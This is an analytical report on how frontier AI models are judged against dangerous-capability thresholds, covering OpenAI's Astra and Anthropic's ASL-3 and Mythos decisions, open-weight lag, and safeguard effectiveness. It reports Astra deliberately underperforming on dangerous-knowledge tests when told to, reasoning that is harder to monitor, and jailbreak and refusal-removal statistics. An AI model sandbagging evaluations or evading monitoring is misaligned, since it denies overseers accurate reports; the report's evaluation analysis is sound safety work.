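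The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, can do that work. In an October 2024 memorandum, the president directed the department to build facilities for testing AI models on nuclear and radiological risks, including tests that use classified information. Anthropic had begun working with the NNSA earlier that year.

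In outline, the developer provides a model, and government specialists question it in a secure setting and compare its answers with what they know. They can then tell the developer whether they found a problem and roughly what kind, without revealing the questions or the correct answers. Anthropic said in 2025 that the NNSA gives it only high-level metrics and guidance, and that it doesn't publish the results.

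These tests have an advantage over the biological ones because the specialists can ask about the actual danger instead of a harmless substitute. They can also recognise a wrong answer that would fool an outsider, and they know which facts are already public.

When the test details are secret, a developer that receives only a summary can't easily tell whether a low score reflects the model's limits or the testers' failure to draw out its full ability. The specialists depend on the developer for a version of the model that won't refuse their questions. Outsiders usually have neither the test details nor access to that version.

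Some of the evidence can be shared safely. In 2025 Anthropic and the NNSA announced a classifier they had built together to tell worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones. The agency could supply general signs of danger without handing over weapon designs.

A model's answers also matter less for nuclear weapons than for biological ones, because knowledge is only part of what a nuclear weapon requires. Highly enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to make and closely guarded, and a chatbot can't supply them. This is somewhat reassuring about small groups, but much less so about a state that already has the material and lacks only expertise. The public is least likely to see the test results most relevant to that case.

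## Turning test results into a threshold judgement

When testing ends, an assessor must decide from the scores, expert opinions and failed attempts whether the model is above the threshold. Often the evidence doesn't settle the question, and the assessor can only say that they can't rule out that the model is above it. Several of the most important judgements so far have been of this kind, and developers have usually responded by treating the model as if it were above the threshold.

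### Ruling out and ruling in

If any model above the threshold would almost certainly pass a test, then a model that fails it is probably below the threshold. Showing that a model is above the threshold takes a test that only such a model could pass, and few tests work well for both purposes.

Virology questions mostly help rule out a threshold, because a model that can't answer them is unlikely to guide a novice through making a weapon. Writing working exploits for fully defended products is much closer to what OpenAI's Critical level describes, so success is direct evidence for that level. Failure is weaker evidence against it, since the model might have succeeded against a different product. OpenAI also notes in its compliance framework that some tests can help rule out a threshold, but that passing them doesn't establish that a model has reached it.

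OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out two stages of evidence. The company first runs automated tests, each with a pass mark fixed in advance. It may then run "deep dives", which are slower studies such as expert testing or laboratory work. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reads the results and either judges whether the model has crossed the threshold or asks for a deep dive. The group has no formula for combining the scores. Both judgements were fairly easy for Astra, which passed three of the four biology tests for High and none of the four for Critical, but the framework has no rule for a model that passes two.

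OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools or prompts may improve its results. This makes "below the threshold" the hardest conclusion to defend. Counting refusals as correct answers helps, because a model that still fails is probably below the threshold. If a model passes only because its refusals were counted as correct, as Astra did on the test of tacit knowledge, the assessor can conclude only "cannot rule out".

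A finding that a model is below a threshold would also be unreliable if the model deliberately did badly. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model doing this covertly. This isn't evidence that Astra underperforms without being told to, but it makes the finding that Astra is below Critical in biology less secure than the finding that it is above Critical in cybersecurity, because a model can fail a test on purpose but can't fake a working exploit.

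### How much a run of failures proves

Suppose a model fails a task in all of 20 independent runs. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^20. Setting this chance at 5% gives the highest success rate that the result still allows at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

A model that succeeds about one time in seven could therefore fail every run. Testers would need about 300 runs without a success to bring the limit down to 1%. Those runs would cost about $50,000 at $168 each, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on the Zero Energy range. A large developer can easily afford that, but nobody could repeat a laboratory trial with human participants 300 times.

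The same calculation weakens one of the more reassuring results for Astra, its failure on all seven of Irregular's hardest challenges. If those seven were a random sample of equally difficult targets, Astra could still beat about 35% of such targets.

An attacker can also keep trying. If each independent attempt succeeds 2% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is:

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87

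Testers who ran the same model 20 times would see no successes about two-thirds of the time. They could then honestly report a score of zero, even though the model would probably succeed for an attacker who kept trying.

Both calculations depend on the attempts being independent, and often they aren't. An average success rate of 2% might mean that the model has a small chance against every target, or that it always beats two targets in a hundred and never beats the other 98. In the second case, repeating an attempt on the same target doesn't improve the odds. Testers can tell the two cases apart by making repeated attempts on each target and reporting the results for each one separately. The difference matters most when an attacker wants a particular victim, because an attacker who will accept any victim can move on to the next.

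### When to treat a model as above the threshold

An assessor who can't settle whether a model is above the threshold still has to choose which protections to apply. Let *P* be the probability, given all the evidence, that the model is above the threshold. Let C1 be the loss from a false alarm, where the developer applies stronger protections to a model that doesn't need them. Let C2 be the loss from a miss, where the developer applies weaker protections to a model that needs stronger ones.

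Treating the model as above the threshold has an expected cost of (1 − P) × C1, and treating it as below has an expected cost of P × C2. Treating it as above is therefore cheaper when:

P > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the cut-off for acting is a 50% probability that the model is over the threshold. If a miss is nine times as bad, the cut-off is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the cut-off is 1%. This is the main reason for acting on "cannot rule out". A developer that waited until it was 90% sure would be treating a false alarm as nine times as bad as a miss, which is implausible for weapons that could kill thousands of people.

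*P* differs from the 95% confidence in the calculation about 20 runs. To estimate *P*, the assessor also has to judge how likely it was, before the test, that the model was above the threshold, and how closely the test tracks the threshold. Suppose the odds were even before the test, and that 95% of models above the threshold would pass, as would 40% of those below it. A failure would lower *P* to about 8%, while a pass would raise it only to about 70%.

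With a cut-off of 10%, the model that failed the test would get the ordinary protections, and the model that passed would get the stronger ones, despite a 30% chance that it didn't need them. "We can't rule it out" would accurately describe the second model. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how a test can justify a precaution without coming close to proving that the model is dangerous.

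Companies don't publish a cut-off of this kind. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Each company's decisions imply some cut-off, but outsiders can't check whether it stays the same from one model to the next.

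### Why neither cost is well known

Astra provides some of the best public evidence on the burden of precautions. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it monitored. It also reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from securing its research environments, but gave no total. OpenAI would have borne much of this burden anyway because of the Hugging Face incident, and later models will benefit from the same security work, so it is unclear how much of the burden to attribute to the Astra judgement.

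A false alarm harms users too. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). In cybersecurity, a false alarm can even make people less safe by keeping a useful tool from some of those who find and fix software flaws.

The harm from a miss is even harder to estimate. It is the additional harm to expect because the protections were too weak, not the harm from the worst possible attack. It depends on how many capable people try to misuse the model and on whether stronger protections would have stopped them.

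Suppose an attack would cause $200 billion in damage, which is within OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and a false alarm costs $20 million. If a miss raises the chance of the attack by 1 in 1,000, the expected cost of the miss is $200 million and the cut-off is about 9%. If it raises the chance by 1 in 100,000, the expected cost is $2 million and the cut-off is about 91%. Nobody can measure the difference between those two probabilities, yet it determines whether the developer should act on a slight suspicion or wait for near certainty.

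There is still a case for precaution despite this uncertainty, because a developer that wrongly judges a model dangerous can usually correct the mistake within weeks by relaxing the protections, but it may never be able to undo the harm from a dangerous model it judged safe. This favours a lower cut-off than one based on the central estimates alone, especially for open-weight models, which a developer can't recall.

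### The precedent of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic took a precautionary step of this kind when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy at the time grouped protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model needed the higher level unless Anthropic had determined that it was "sufficiently far below" the threshold, so Anthropic had to show that the model was safe enough for the lower level.

Anthropic had run all its earlier models under ASL-2. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 even though it hadn't determined whether the model needed it. The company did rule out the need for anything stronger. A developer can therefore be unsure whether a model needs one level of protection but confident that it doesn't need the next, so precaution doesn't escalate without limit.

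*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says Anthropic had judged that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need ASL-3, but started work on the protections for later models. By the time Opus 4 was ready, the company had classifiers for weapons-related requests and more than 100 security controls, so it could apply the protections while unsure whether the model needed them, without delaying the release to build them.

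Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold. But its later models were more capable, and in September 2026 it was still taking the same precaution with Opus 5.5. A provisional judgement can last a long time when the developer has fresh reasons to doubt that each new model is below the threshold.

### How OpenAI reached its judgement on Astra

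On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity. It had come to this conclusion the night before, after several days of strong results on internal tests and assessments by experts, and was still testing the model. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI had changed its judgement from "cannot rule out" to "meets".

OpenAI then paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training. It also voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios suggested this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing work on its own model because of cyber risks.

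The pause was only partial, and it is unclear whether the *Preparedness Framework*'s call for a halt at Critical applies to a model that only might be Critical. The framework also requires extra safeguards during development for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, and a partial pause fits that requirement better. But the framework describes only the High safeguards in detail, so OpenAI had to work out what Critical required while already handling a model that might be Critical.

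On August 18, a significant number of Astra training and testing jobs were still on hold. OpenAI was moving safety research to the new, more secure environments first. It had also paused some training for two weeks in response to the Hugging Face incident, not the finding about Astra. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28.

On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. It cited further evidence of the kind that can show a model meets the threshold, including attacks on a hardened browser and operating system. This changed little about how OpenAI handled Astra internally, because the company had already acted on its doubts. OpenAI separately judged that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, which was the more consequential part of the announcement. It planned to limit the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers at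 first.

OpenAI released Astra and its system card on September 3. The card didn't change the conclusion about the threshold, but it let outsiders examine much more of the evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. OpenAI's rules allow it to release a model that reaches Critical if it considers the safeguards sufficient. But outside experts had only two days between the announcement that Astra "meets" the threshold and its release, which was too little time for a serious challenge.

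### Who decides inside the company

Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group assesses the model's capabilities and the risk that remains after safeguards, then makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone they designate, makes the final decision. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

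The advisory group has limited independence. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and chair to one-year terms, which leadership can renew. The chair makes final decisions for the group when needed. Leadership can also act without the group, so the group cannot block a decision by delaying its advice. This arrangement makes clear who is responsible, but a chief executive who wanted to release a model could overrule the group, and only the board could stop them.

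In its announcements about Astra, OpenAI attributes the conclusions to "we" and doesn't say what the advisory group recommended or whether anyone disagreed. The framework lets employees request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive material, but the public has no equivalent right. A short account of any dissent would help outsiders tell whether the judgement was clear or close.

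Other companies often disclose even less about who decides. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve policies did not make clear who had the final say or a veto. Only Anthropic described in detail a role similar to a dedicated executive risk officer, and seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. The researchers scored written commitments, so some companies may have better arrangements than they publish.

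### Does precaution make the label uninformative?

If a developer uses a cut-off of 10%, it treats a model with a 12% chance of being above the threshold the same as one with a 95% chance. A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post about the Opus 4 release, wondered how reaching ASL-3 differed from being treated as if the model had reached it. The protections were the same in both cases, but the difference mattered a great deal to anyone trying to learn how dangerous the model was.

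A precautionary rating can hide large differences between models. OpenAI gave both ChatGPT agent and Astra a precautionary High rating for biology, although Astra is a much stronger model. Weak testing can also lead to a precautionary rating, because it lets a company rule out very little.

Developers should publish the conclusion and the response separately. OpenAI did this with Astra's cyber rating, using "cannot rule out" and "meets" to show how the evidence had changed even though many of the protections were the same. A developer could go further by giving a rough probability and naming the result that would change its mind. Dropping the precaution would be a poor way to make the label more informative, because it would leave a possibly dangerous model under weaker protections while the developer looked for proof.

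### Does commercial pressure bias the judgement?

A company bears most of the losses from a false alarm, through delays and lost sales, while the public would bear most of the harm from a miss. Suppose a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, but the company counts only a tenth of that harm because the rest falls on other people. Its cut-off for judging the model a threat then rises from a 10% probability to about 53%, even if nobody falsifies a test result.

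OpenAI's circumstances in summer 2026 gave critics reason to worry. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and that Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who previously led AI safety teams there, had left. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that the research leaders for each risk area reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). These events show that people and reporting lines were changing, but not that anyone distorted the judgement on Astra.

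OpenAI gave its own model the highest rating and delayed it, which is some evidence against the objection. This evidence is modest because a Critical rating also advertises how powerful the model is. The UK AI Security Institute's later results are stronger evidence because they support the rating and come from testers who had nothing to gain from selling Astra.

Bias would be harder to detect in a decision that a model was below a threshold, because a company that wrongly reached that conclusion would release the model with ordinary protections and the release would look like any other. Commercial pressure could also affect a company's judgement that its safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI made that judgement about Astra only 25 days after first announcing its doubts.

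Setting the cut-off and the required evidence before testing would leave less room for bias. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, proposes a related change: requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration. Safety cases would put the burden of proof on the developer, as Anthropic's policy did in 2025, but they would do little about commercial pressure unless someone outside the company could reject the argument.

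## Whether the threat is new and how soon it could arrive

A model above a threshold could help someone do severe harm, but the harm will happen only if five conditions hold. Someone must want to do it, have access to the model, and have whatever skill and resources the model doesn't supply. The target must be vulnerable, and its defenders must have too little time to protect it.

An assessor who calls a threat *imminent* makes a claim about all five conditions, but none of the main frameworks in force seems to define the word. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind set levels of capability or risk without time limits. OpenAI's criterion that a harm be "instantaneous or irremediable" partly concerns how fast people would feel the harm once an attack began, not how soon an attack might begin. California's SB 53 requires developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent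 risk of death or serious injury, but does not define "imminent".

A workable definition would compare two lengths of time. A threat is imminent if a willing attacker could obtain and use the capability sooner than defenders could protect the likely targets. Different evidence bears on each condition:

| Condition | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|
| Intent | Intelligence on hostile groups and states; accounts that developers have banned for misuse |
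| Access | Working jailbreaks, stolen weights, or an open-weight model of equal ability |
| Skill and resources | Uplift trials; how much the attackers in real cases knew and spent |
| A vulnerable target | How many systems have the weakness, and what other defences they have |
| Too little time | How long defenders took to write and install past fixes |

Developers are badly placed to judge intent because they see only their own customers and cannot monitor anyone who downloads a model. Rosen and Covino, in *After Mythos*, propose that US intelligence agencies develop warning indicators for dangerous AI capabilities and tie them to predetermined responses, such as stronger export controls. This would come closer to a test of whether a threat is imminent than anything in the companies' policies.

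The conditions also affect one another, since a better model reduces the skill an attacker needs. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He left his résumé on a server he used for the attacks, and his requests to the models were often vague. The two models flagged a total of ten policy violations in more than 1,000 sessions. All five conditions clearly held for those companies, even though the models were well below today's best.

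An attacker still needs materials and a laboratory to make a biological weapon, and uranium or plutonium to make a nuclear one. A hacker may need little more than a computer and some money, so a cyber capability can become an imminent threat much faster. Most of the evidence on timing comes from cybersecurity.

### What the model adds

*Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and models make possible. If attackers can already do something with a free model, restricting another model that does the same thing won't stop them, and it takes a useful tool away from everyone else.

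Uren applied this argument to Anthropic's Mythos models in June 2026. He thought the hacker in his example could have got the same level of automation from Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on the user's own machine. He called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle".

Uren was probably right about ordinary hacking, but that isn't why Anthropic restricted Mythos. He accepted that open-weight models couldn't yet run fully automated campaigns. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the best open-weight model for cyberattacks when it came out that month, but CAISI judged it "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". In June 2026, Mythos 5 added little to the danger for a poorly defended company, but much more to the danger of someone finding new flaws in well-protected software.

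The answer also depends on which model is the baseline. On Moonshot's own hacking test, its Kimi K3.1 Pro was a large advance over the company's previous model, solving more than twice as many tasks. But it did slightly worse than DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash, so it added nothing by that comparison.

The main weakness of the argument is that each release can raise the baseline for the next. Suppose attackers can break into 40% of important systems with the tools they have, and then five new models are released, each raising that figure by five points. Every developer can truthfully say its own model added little, but attackers can now break into 65%. Two companies with equally strong models could each cite the other's model and conclude that their own release adds nothing.

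People who favour judging models by marginal risk can reply that a developer doesn't lower the baseline by refusing to take part. If equally capable weights are already on thousands of computers, withholding one more model doesn't reduce what attackers can do. That seems correct, but it supports a narrower rule than companies might like. When a developer estimates the risk its model adds, it should discount only what attackers can get now and will still have next year. A downloadable model meets that standard, but a rival's closed model doesn't, because the rival may have effective classifiers and can withdraw the model.

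Marginal risk is therefore a reasonable guide to whether withholding a particular model would help. But governments deciding how fast to strengthen defences need to know how much danger the world faces. Marginal risk is a poor measure of that, and the fixed baselines in OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds are better.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers estimate how soon a capability will be free to download by measuring the *lag*, the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it.

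Estimates of how far open-weight models are behind the frontier differ with the ability tested. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* covers both general and cyber ability. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses the institute's own hacking tasks and cyber ranges. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses an index of general ability.

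| Estimate | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber ranges | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 93 days, or about 3 months |

The best single estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind the leading models in cyberattacks is six to seven months, because it is recent and measures the right ability. The three-month figure suggests that the lag could shrink. Open-weight models seem to fall further behind on long attacks than on short tasks, although AISI considers its results from cyber ranges, which test long attacks, weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks. AISI also made no special effort to get the best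 performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be somewhat shorter.

Public tests may understate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 benchmarks and found a lag of roughly 8 to 10 months on tests with private data, but only 4 to 6 months on public ones.

Raschka's figure also depends on the date it was measured. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and 93 days behind on December 3 only because another 29 days had passed. That level of ability therefore took 64 days to become freely available. For any stronger ability that closed models reached soon afterwards, 93 days is a minimum that grows daily until the next open-weight release.

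### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic had to decide what to do with Claude Mythos Preview, which became the first model to finish the UK's 32-step cyber range. Over a few weeks the company had used it to find thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of them without human guidance. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for strong security, for 27 years.

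Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (April 7, 2026) that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it wanted to test them on a less risky Opus model. But it also expected similar abilities to spread soon, possibly to developers who cared less about safety. Withholding the model could only delay wide access to such abilities, so Anthropic gave it to people who could fix software in the meantime.

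Eleven outside organisations joined Project Glasswing at its launch, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

The project later took in about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. By then the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, a summary of the company's announcement. This is good evidence that restricting access had some use, but weaker evidence that the software became safer, because a flaw stays dangerous until someone writes a fix and users install it. Rosen and Covino similarly argue that limited access gives defenders an advantage only if they share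 information fast enough to patch in time.

In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic hoped for "a permanent advantage for defenders". A temporary head start can't provide that by itself. Once attackers had similar models, defenders would still have to find and fix flaws faster than attackers could exploit them.

The strict version of the restriction ended nine weeks after the April announcement, when Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale with safeguards. In October it opened three levels of access, with fewer blocks on cyber work, to security professionals who qualify.

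### How long the restriction protected defenders

Epoch AI's lag gives a rough answer for Mythos Preview. Counting from the announcement:

April 7 + 6 months = October 7, 2026

April 7 + 7 months = November 7, 2026

An open-weight model should therefore have matched it between those dates. A three-month lag would have ended the protection around July 7.

Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on November 4, 211 days after the announcement. Since that model matched even the later Mythos 5 in the UK institute's tests, the head start had probably ended by then, at least for attacks on simulated networks. The result fits Epoch AI's estimate well, but it is only one case, and another open-weight model may have ended the head start earlier without anyone testing it.

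The same calculation for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, gives a date between March 3 and April 3, 2027. It depends on several assumptions:

- **Open-weight developers keep their pace.** AISI warned in July that its figures couldn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview had made. A large advance might take longer to copy, or distillation might make it faster.
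- **Equal scores mean equal danger.** A model could match Astra on tests and still be worse at avoiding detection, or cheap enough to use on many more targets. AISI estimated that a long range run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which got less far.
- **Attackers have no quicker route.** Theft or a good jailbreak could end the protection at once. So could a rival's product with weak safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed a jump in cyber ability in the same month as Mythos Preview.
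- **Defenders start on the first day.** Organisations that joined Project Glasswing later had less time, and those outside it had to wait for others to find their flaws.

### The Five Eyes warning

In June 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint warning about frontier models. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* reports that they expected advanced hacking abilities to become broadly available within the year, despite AI companies' efforts to restrict them.

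The agencies cited no classified evidence. They may well have had some, but the public can't count it in their favor, and their forecast is close to what the published lags already implied. The release of K3.1 Pro less than five months later suggests they were about right on access.

A forecast about access doesn't show that a particular attack is imminent, and the agencies' advice reflects this. They urged organisations to replace old systems, install fixes sooner, disconnect what doesn't need to be online, control who can log in, and plan for incidents. These steps make targets less vulnerable and shorten the time needed to protect them, the two conditions defenders can do most about. They don't affect who has the models or what those people intend.

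### The race to fix PHP

In October 2026, defenders had to fix two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. Under the right conditions, the flaws let someone without an account run code on a web server.

A developer noticed the first signs of one flaw in 2024. At the time, nobody knew a practical way to exploit it, and every proposed fix had serious drawbacks, so the work repeatedly stalled. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the delay a "structural failure".

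AI removed the reason for waiting. The security firm Calif began an audit on July 30 and reported a working attack on August 11. OpenAI reported the same underlying problem that day, and the security firm Wiz reported it on August 24. PHP's developers released fixes on October 21, 71 days after the first report.

Limits on the strongest models did little to protect PHP during those 71 days. According to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), Calif used only models on general sale, including GPT-5.6 Sol. The firm thought its knowledge of PHP's history mattered more than the model. Early access to a powerful model evidently doesn't guarantee that defenders will find the most important flaws. The foundation had arranged a scan of PHP with Claude Mythos earlier in the year, but it credits the later reports with revealing how serious the problem was.

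PHP's defenders instead tried to keep the flaws secret, which mostly worked for ten weeks and then failed. Identifiers for the flaws began circulating online on October 20. Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack, and the foundation says another company, Chainguard, released software containing the fix before everyone else had it. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that the foundation brought the release forward by a day and that owners took hundreds of websites offline.

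Some attackers had been quicker still. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to October 17. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) points out that these attackers may have stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. If they found the flaws themselves, defenders' lead was much shorter than 71 days.

Attempts to exploit the flaws multiplied after the fixes came out, but by October 30 Whittaker had not seen a first wave of mass hacking. He credits the secrecy, and the luck that the flaws were hard to exploit. But *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports that hackers with links to China used the flaws in a campaign that compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network connected to the US government.

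If Project Glasswing gives defenders a head start of six months, or about 183 days, and a flaw takes 71 days to fix, as PHP's did, they must find it in the first 112 days. For Mythos Preview, that meant by July 28, and Calif's audit hadn't started by then.

Attackers can also study a published fix to learn what was wrong, then try to exploit the flaw before users get the update. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Epoch AI estimates that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models. But an attacker who works from a fix doesn't need a model that can find the flaw, so the lag overstates how long defenders are safe from this kind of attack.

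Many servers will stay exposed for much longer. Greig cites an estimate by Cisco's security researchers that about half of the vulnerable PHP systems may never get the fix, partly because PHP's developers no longer update the older versions. Two days after the October release, another serious PHP flaw became public. Its fix was still on the way on November 19, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*, so attackers had nearly four weeks in which server owners had no official update to install.

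## How mitigations change the assessment

An attacker who doesn't want to wait for an open-weight model to catch up has to get past the protections on a closed one. Developers usually take those protections into account in two steps:

1. The model's unmitigated capability determines which protections it needs.
2. The residual risk, with those protections in place, determines whether the developer may release it.

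OpenAI applied this rule to Astra. The Critical rating meant that Astra needed stronger safeguards, and the company then judged separately that these "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Astra kept its Critical rating because the safeguards affected who could use the model and for what, without changing its capabilities.

The order of the assessment matters because a developer that factored in its safeguards first might conclude that the model wasn't dangerous, and would then have little reason to protect the weights or keep the safeguards working.

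Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two arguments a developer can make for releasing a model. The first is that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm, and the second is that the developer's protections keep people from using that ability. Once tests show that the model has the ability, the developer has to rely on the second argument.

### What each protection can justify

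| Mitigation | What it can justify | If someone takes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Removing training data | Treating the model as less capable | Works until the attacker trains the material back in |
| Trained refusal | Expecting most casual misuse to fail | A skilled attacker can train it away |
| Classifiers | Selling a dangerous model to the public | No effect |
| Access limits | Giving vetted users a version with fewer safeguards | No effect |
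| Monitoring | Expecting to catch misuse that takes many attempts | No effect |
| Weight security | Relying on classifiers, access limits and monitoring | Has already failed |

A simple calculation shows how much theft matters. Let *s* be the share of the unmitigated risk that remains while the safeguards are working, and *q* the probability that someone steals the weights. If a thief faces no safeguards at all, the share of the risk that remains overall is:

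(1 − q) × s + q

If the safeguards remove 99% of the risk and there is a 5% chance that the model will be stolen, about 6% of the original risk remains, mostly from theft. Making the safeguards ten times better would only reduce the total to about 5.1%, whereas halving the chance of theft would reduce it to about 3.5%.

These numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that a theft is as dangerous as selling the model to everyone without safeguards. That would be roughly true if the thief posted the weights online. If a state stole the weights and kept them secret, there would be fewer attackers, but they would be more capable.

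For an open-weight model, *q* is 1, so the developer can claim almost no credit for safeguards unless they would be expensive to reverse. Trained refusals don't seem to be, since OpenAI's researchers removed nearly all of them from gpt-oss.

A safeguard reduces risk only where it is running. OpenAI believes, based on later tests, that the safeguards on its public products in July would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, but it had switched off its classifiers for the test that caused the incident. An assessor therefore needs separate estimates of residual risk for the public product and for the developer's own use of the model.

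OpenAI tightened isolation and monitoring after that incident. It also encrypts the copies of Astra that it saves during training, and requires the model to pass behavioural tests before staff can use it.

### What a 91.5% refusal rate is worth

OpenAI tested whether Astra would refuse forbidden cyber requests when the prompts included jailbreaks. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%.

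It looks less impressive if the attacker can keep trying. The chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is:

1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 0.59

OpenAI presents the refusal rate as an improvement to the model itself, so the rate probably excludes the effect of the classifiers around the model. Suppose a classifier stops 90% of all harmful requests. If it stops the same share of those that Astra fails to refuse, 0.85% of harmful requests get through both layers.

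That assumes the two layers fail independently, but they may not. A prompt that disguises a harmful request well enough to get past Astra may also get past the classifier. In the worst case, every harmful request that Astra fails to refuse is among the 10% that the classifier misses, and the second layer adds no protection.

| Protection | One attempt | Ten independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals | 41% | 99.5% |
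| Astra's refusals | 8.5% | 59% |
| Astra's refusals, plus a classifier that stops half of what gets through | 4.25% | 35% |
| Astra's refusals, plus a classifier that fails independently | 0.85% | 8% |

The classifier figures are hypothetical. A developer can find the real ones by testing the whole system, or by checking how many requests the classifier stops among those the model fails to refuse. Multiplying the results of separate tests isn't enough.

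Repeated attempts by the same attacker aren't fully independent. OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high risk, and it monitors those users across several conversations. The tenth attempt may therefore be harder than the first. But the attacker can also learn from each failure or open a new account.

Getting one request past the safeguards may not help an attacker much. If an attack needs help with 20 separate requests, and each attempt has an 8.5% chance of getting through, the attacker will need about 235 attempts on average, which gives the developer many chances to notice. A universal jailbreak is more dangerous because the attacker only has to find it once.

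### Why test prompts aren't a sample of real attackers

A refusal rate applies to a particular set of prompts, and OpenAI didn't describe the prompts when it announced the 91.5% figure. The company says it retests its models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. This is a sensible way to check that old problems stay fixed, but it provides little evidence of how the model will handle a new technique.

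Real attackers also stop using prompts that fail and share the ones that work. Suppose a model refuses 999 of the 1,000 prompts in a test set, and somebody then posts the one that got through online. A week later, the model would still refuse 99.9% of the test set, but most attackers might be using that one prompt.

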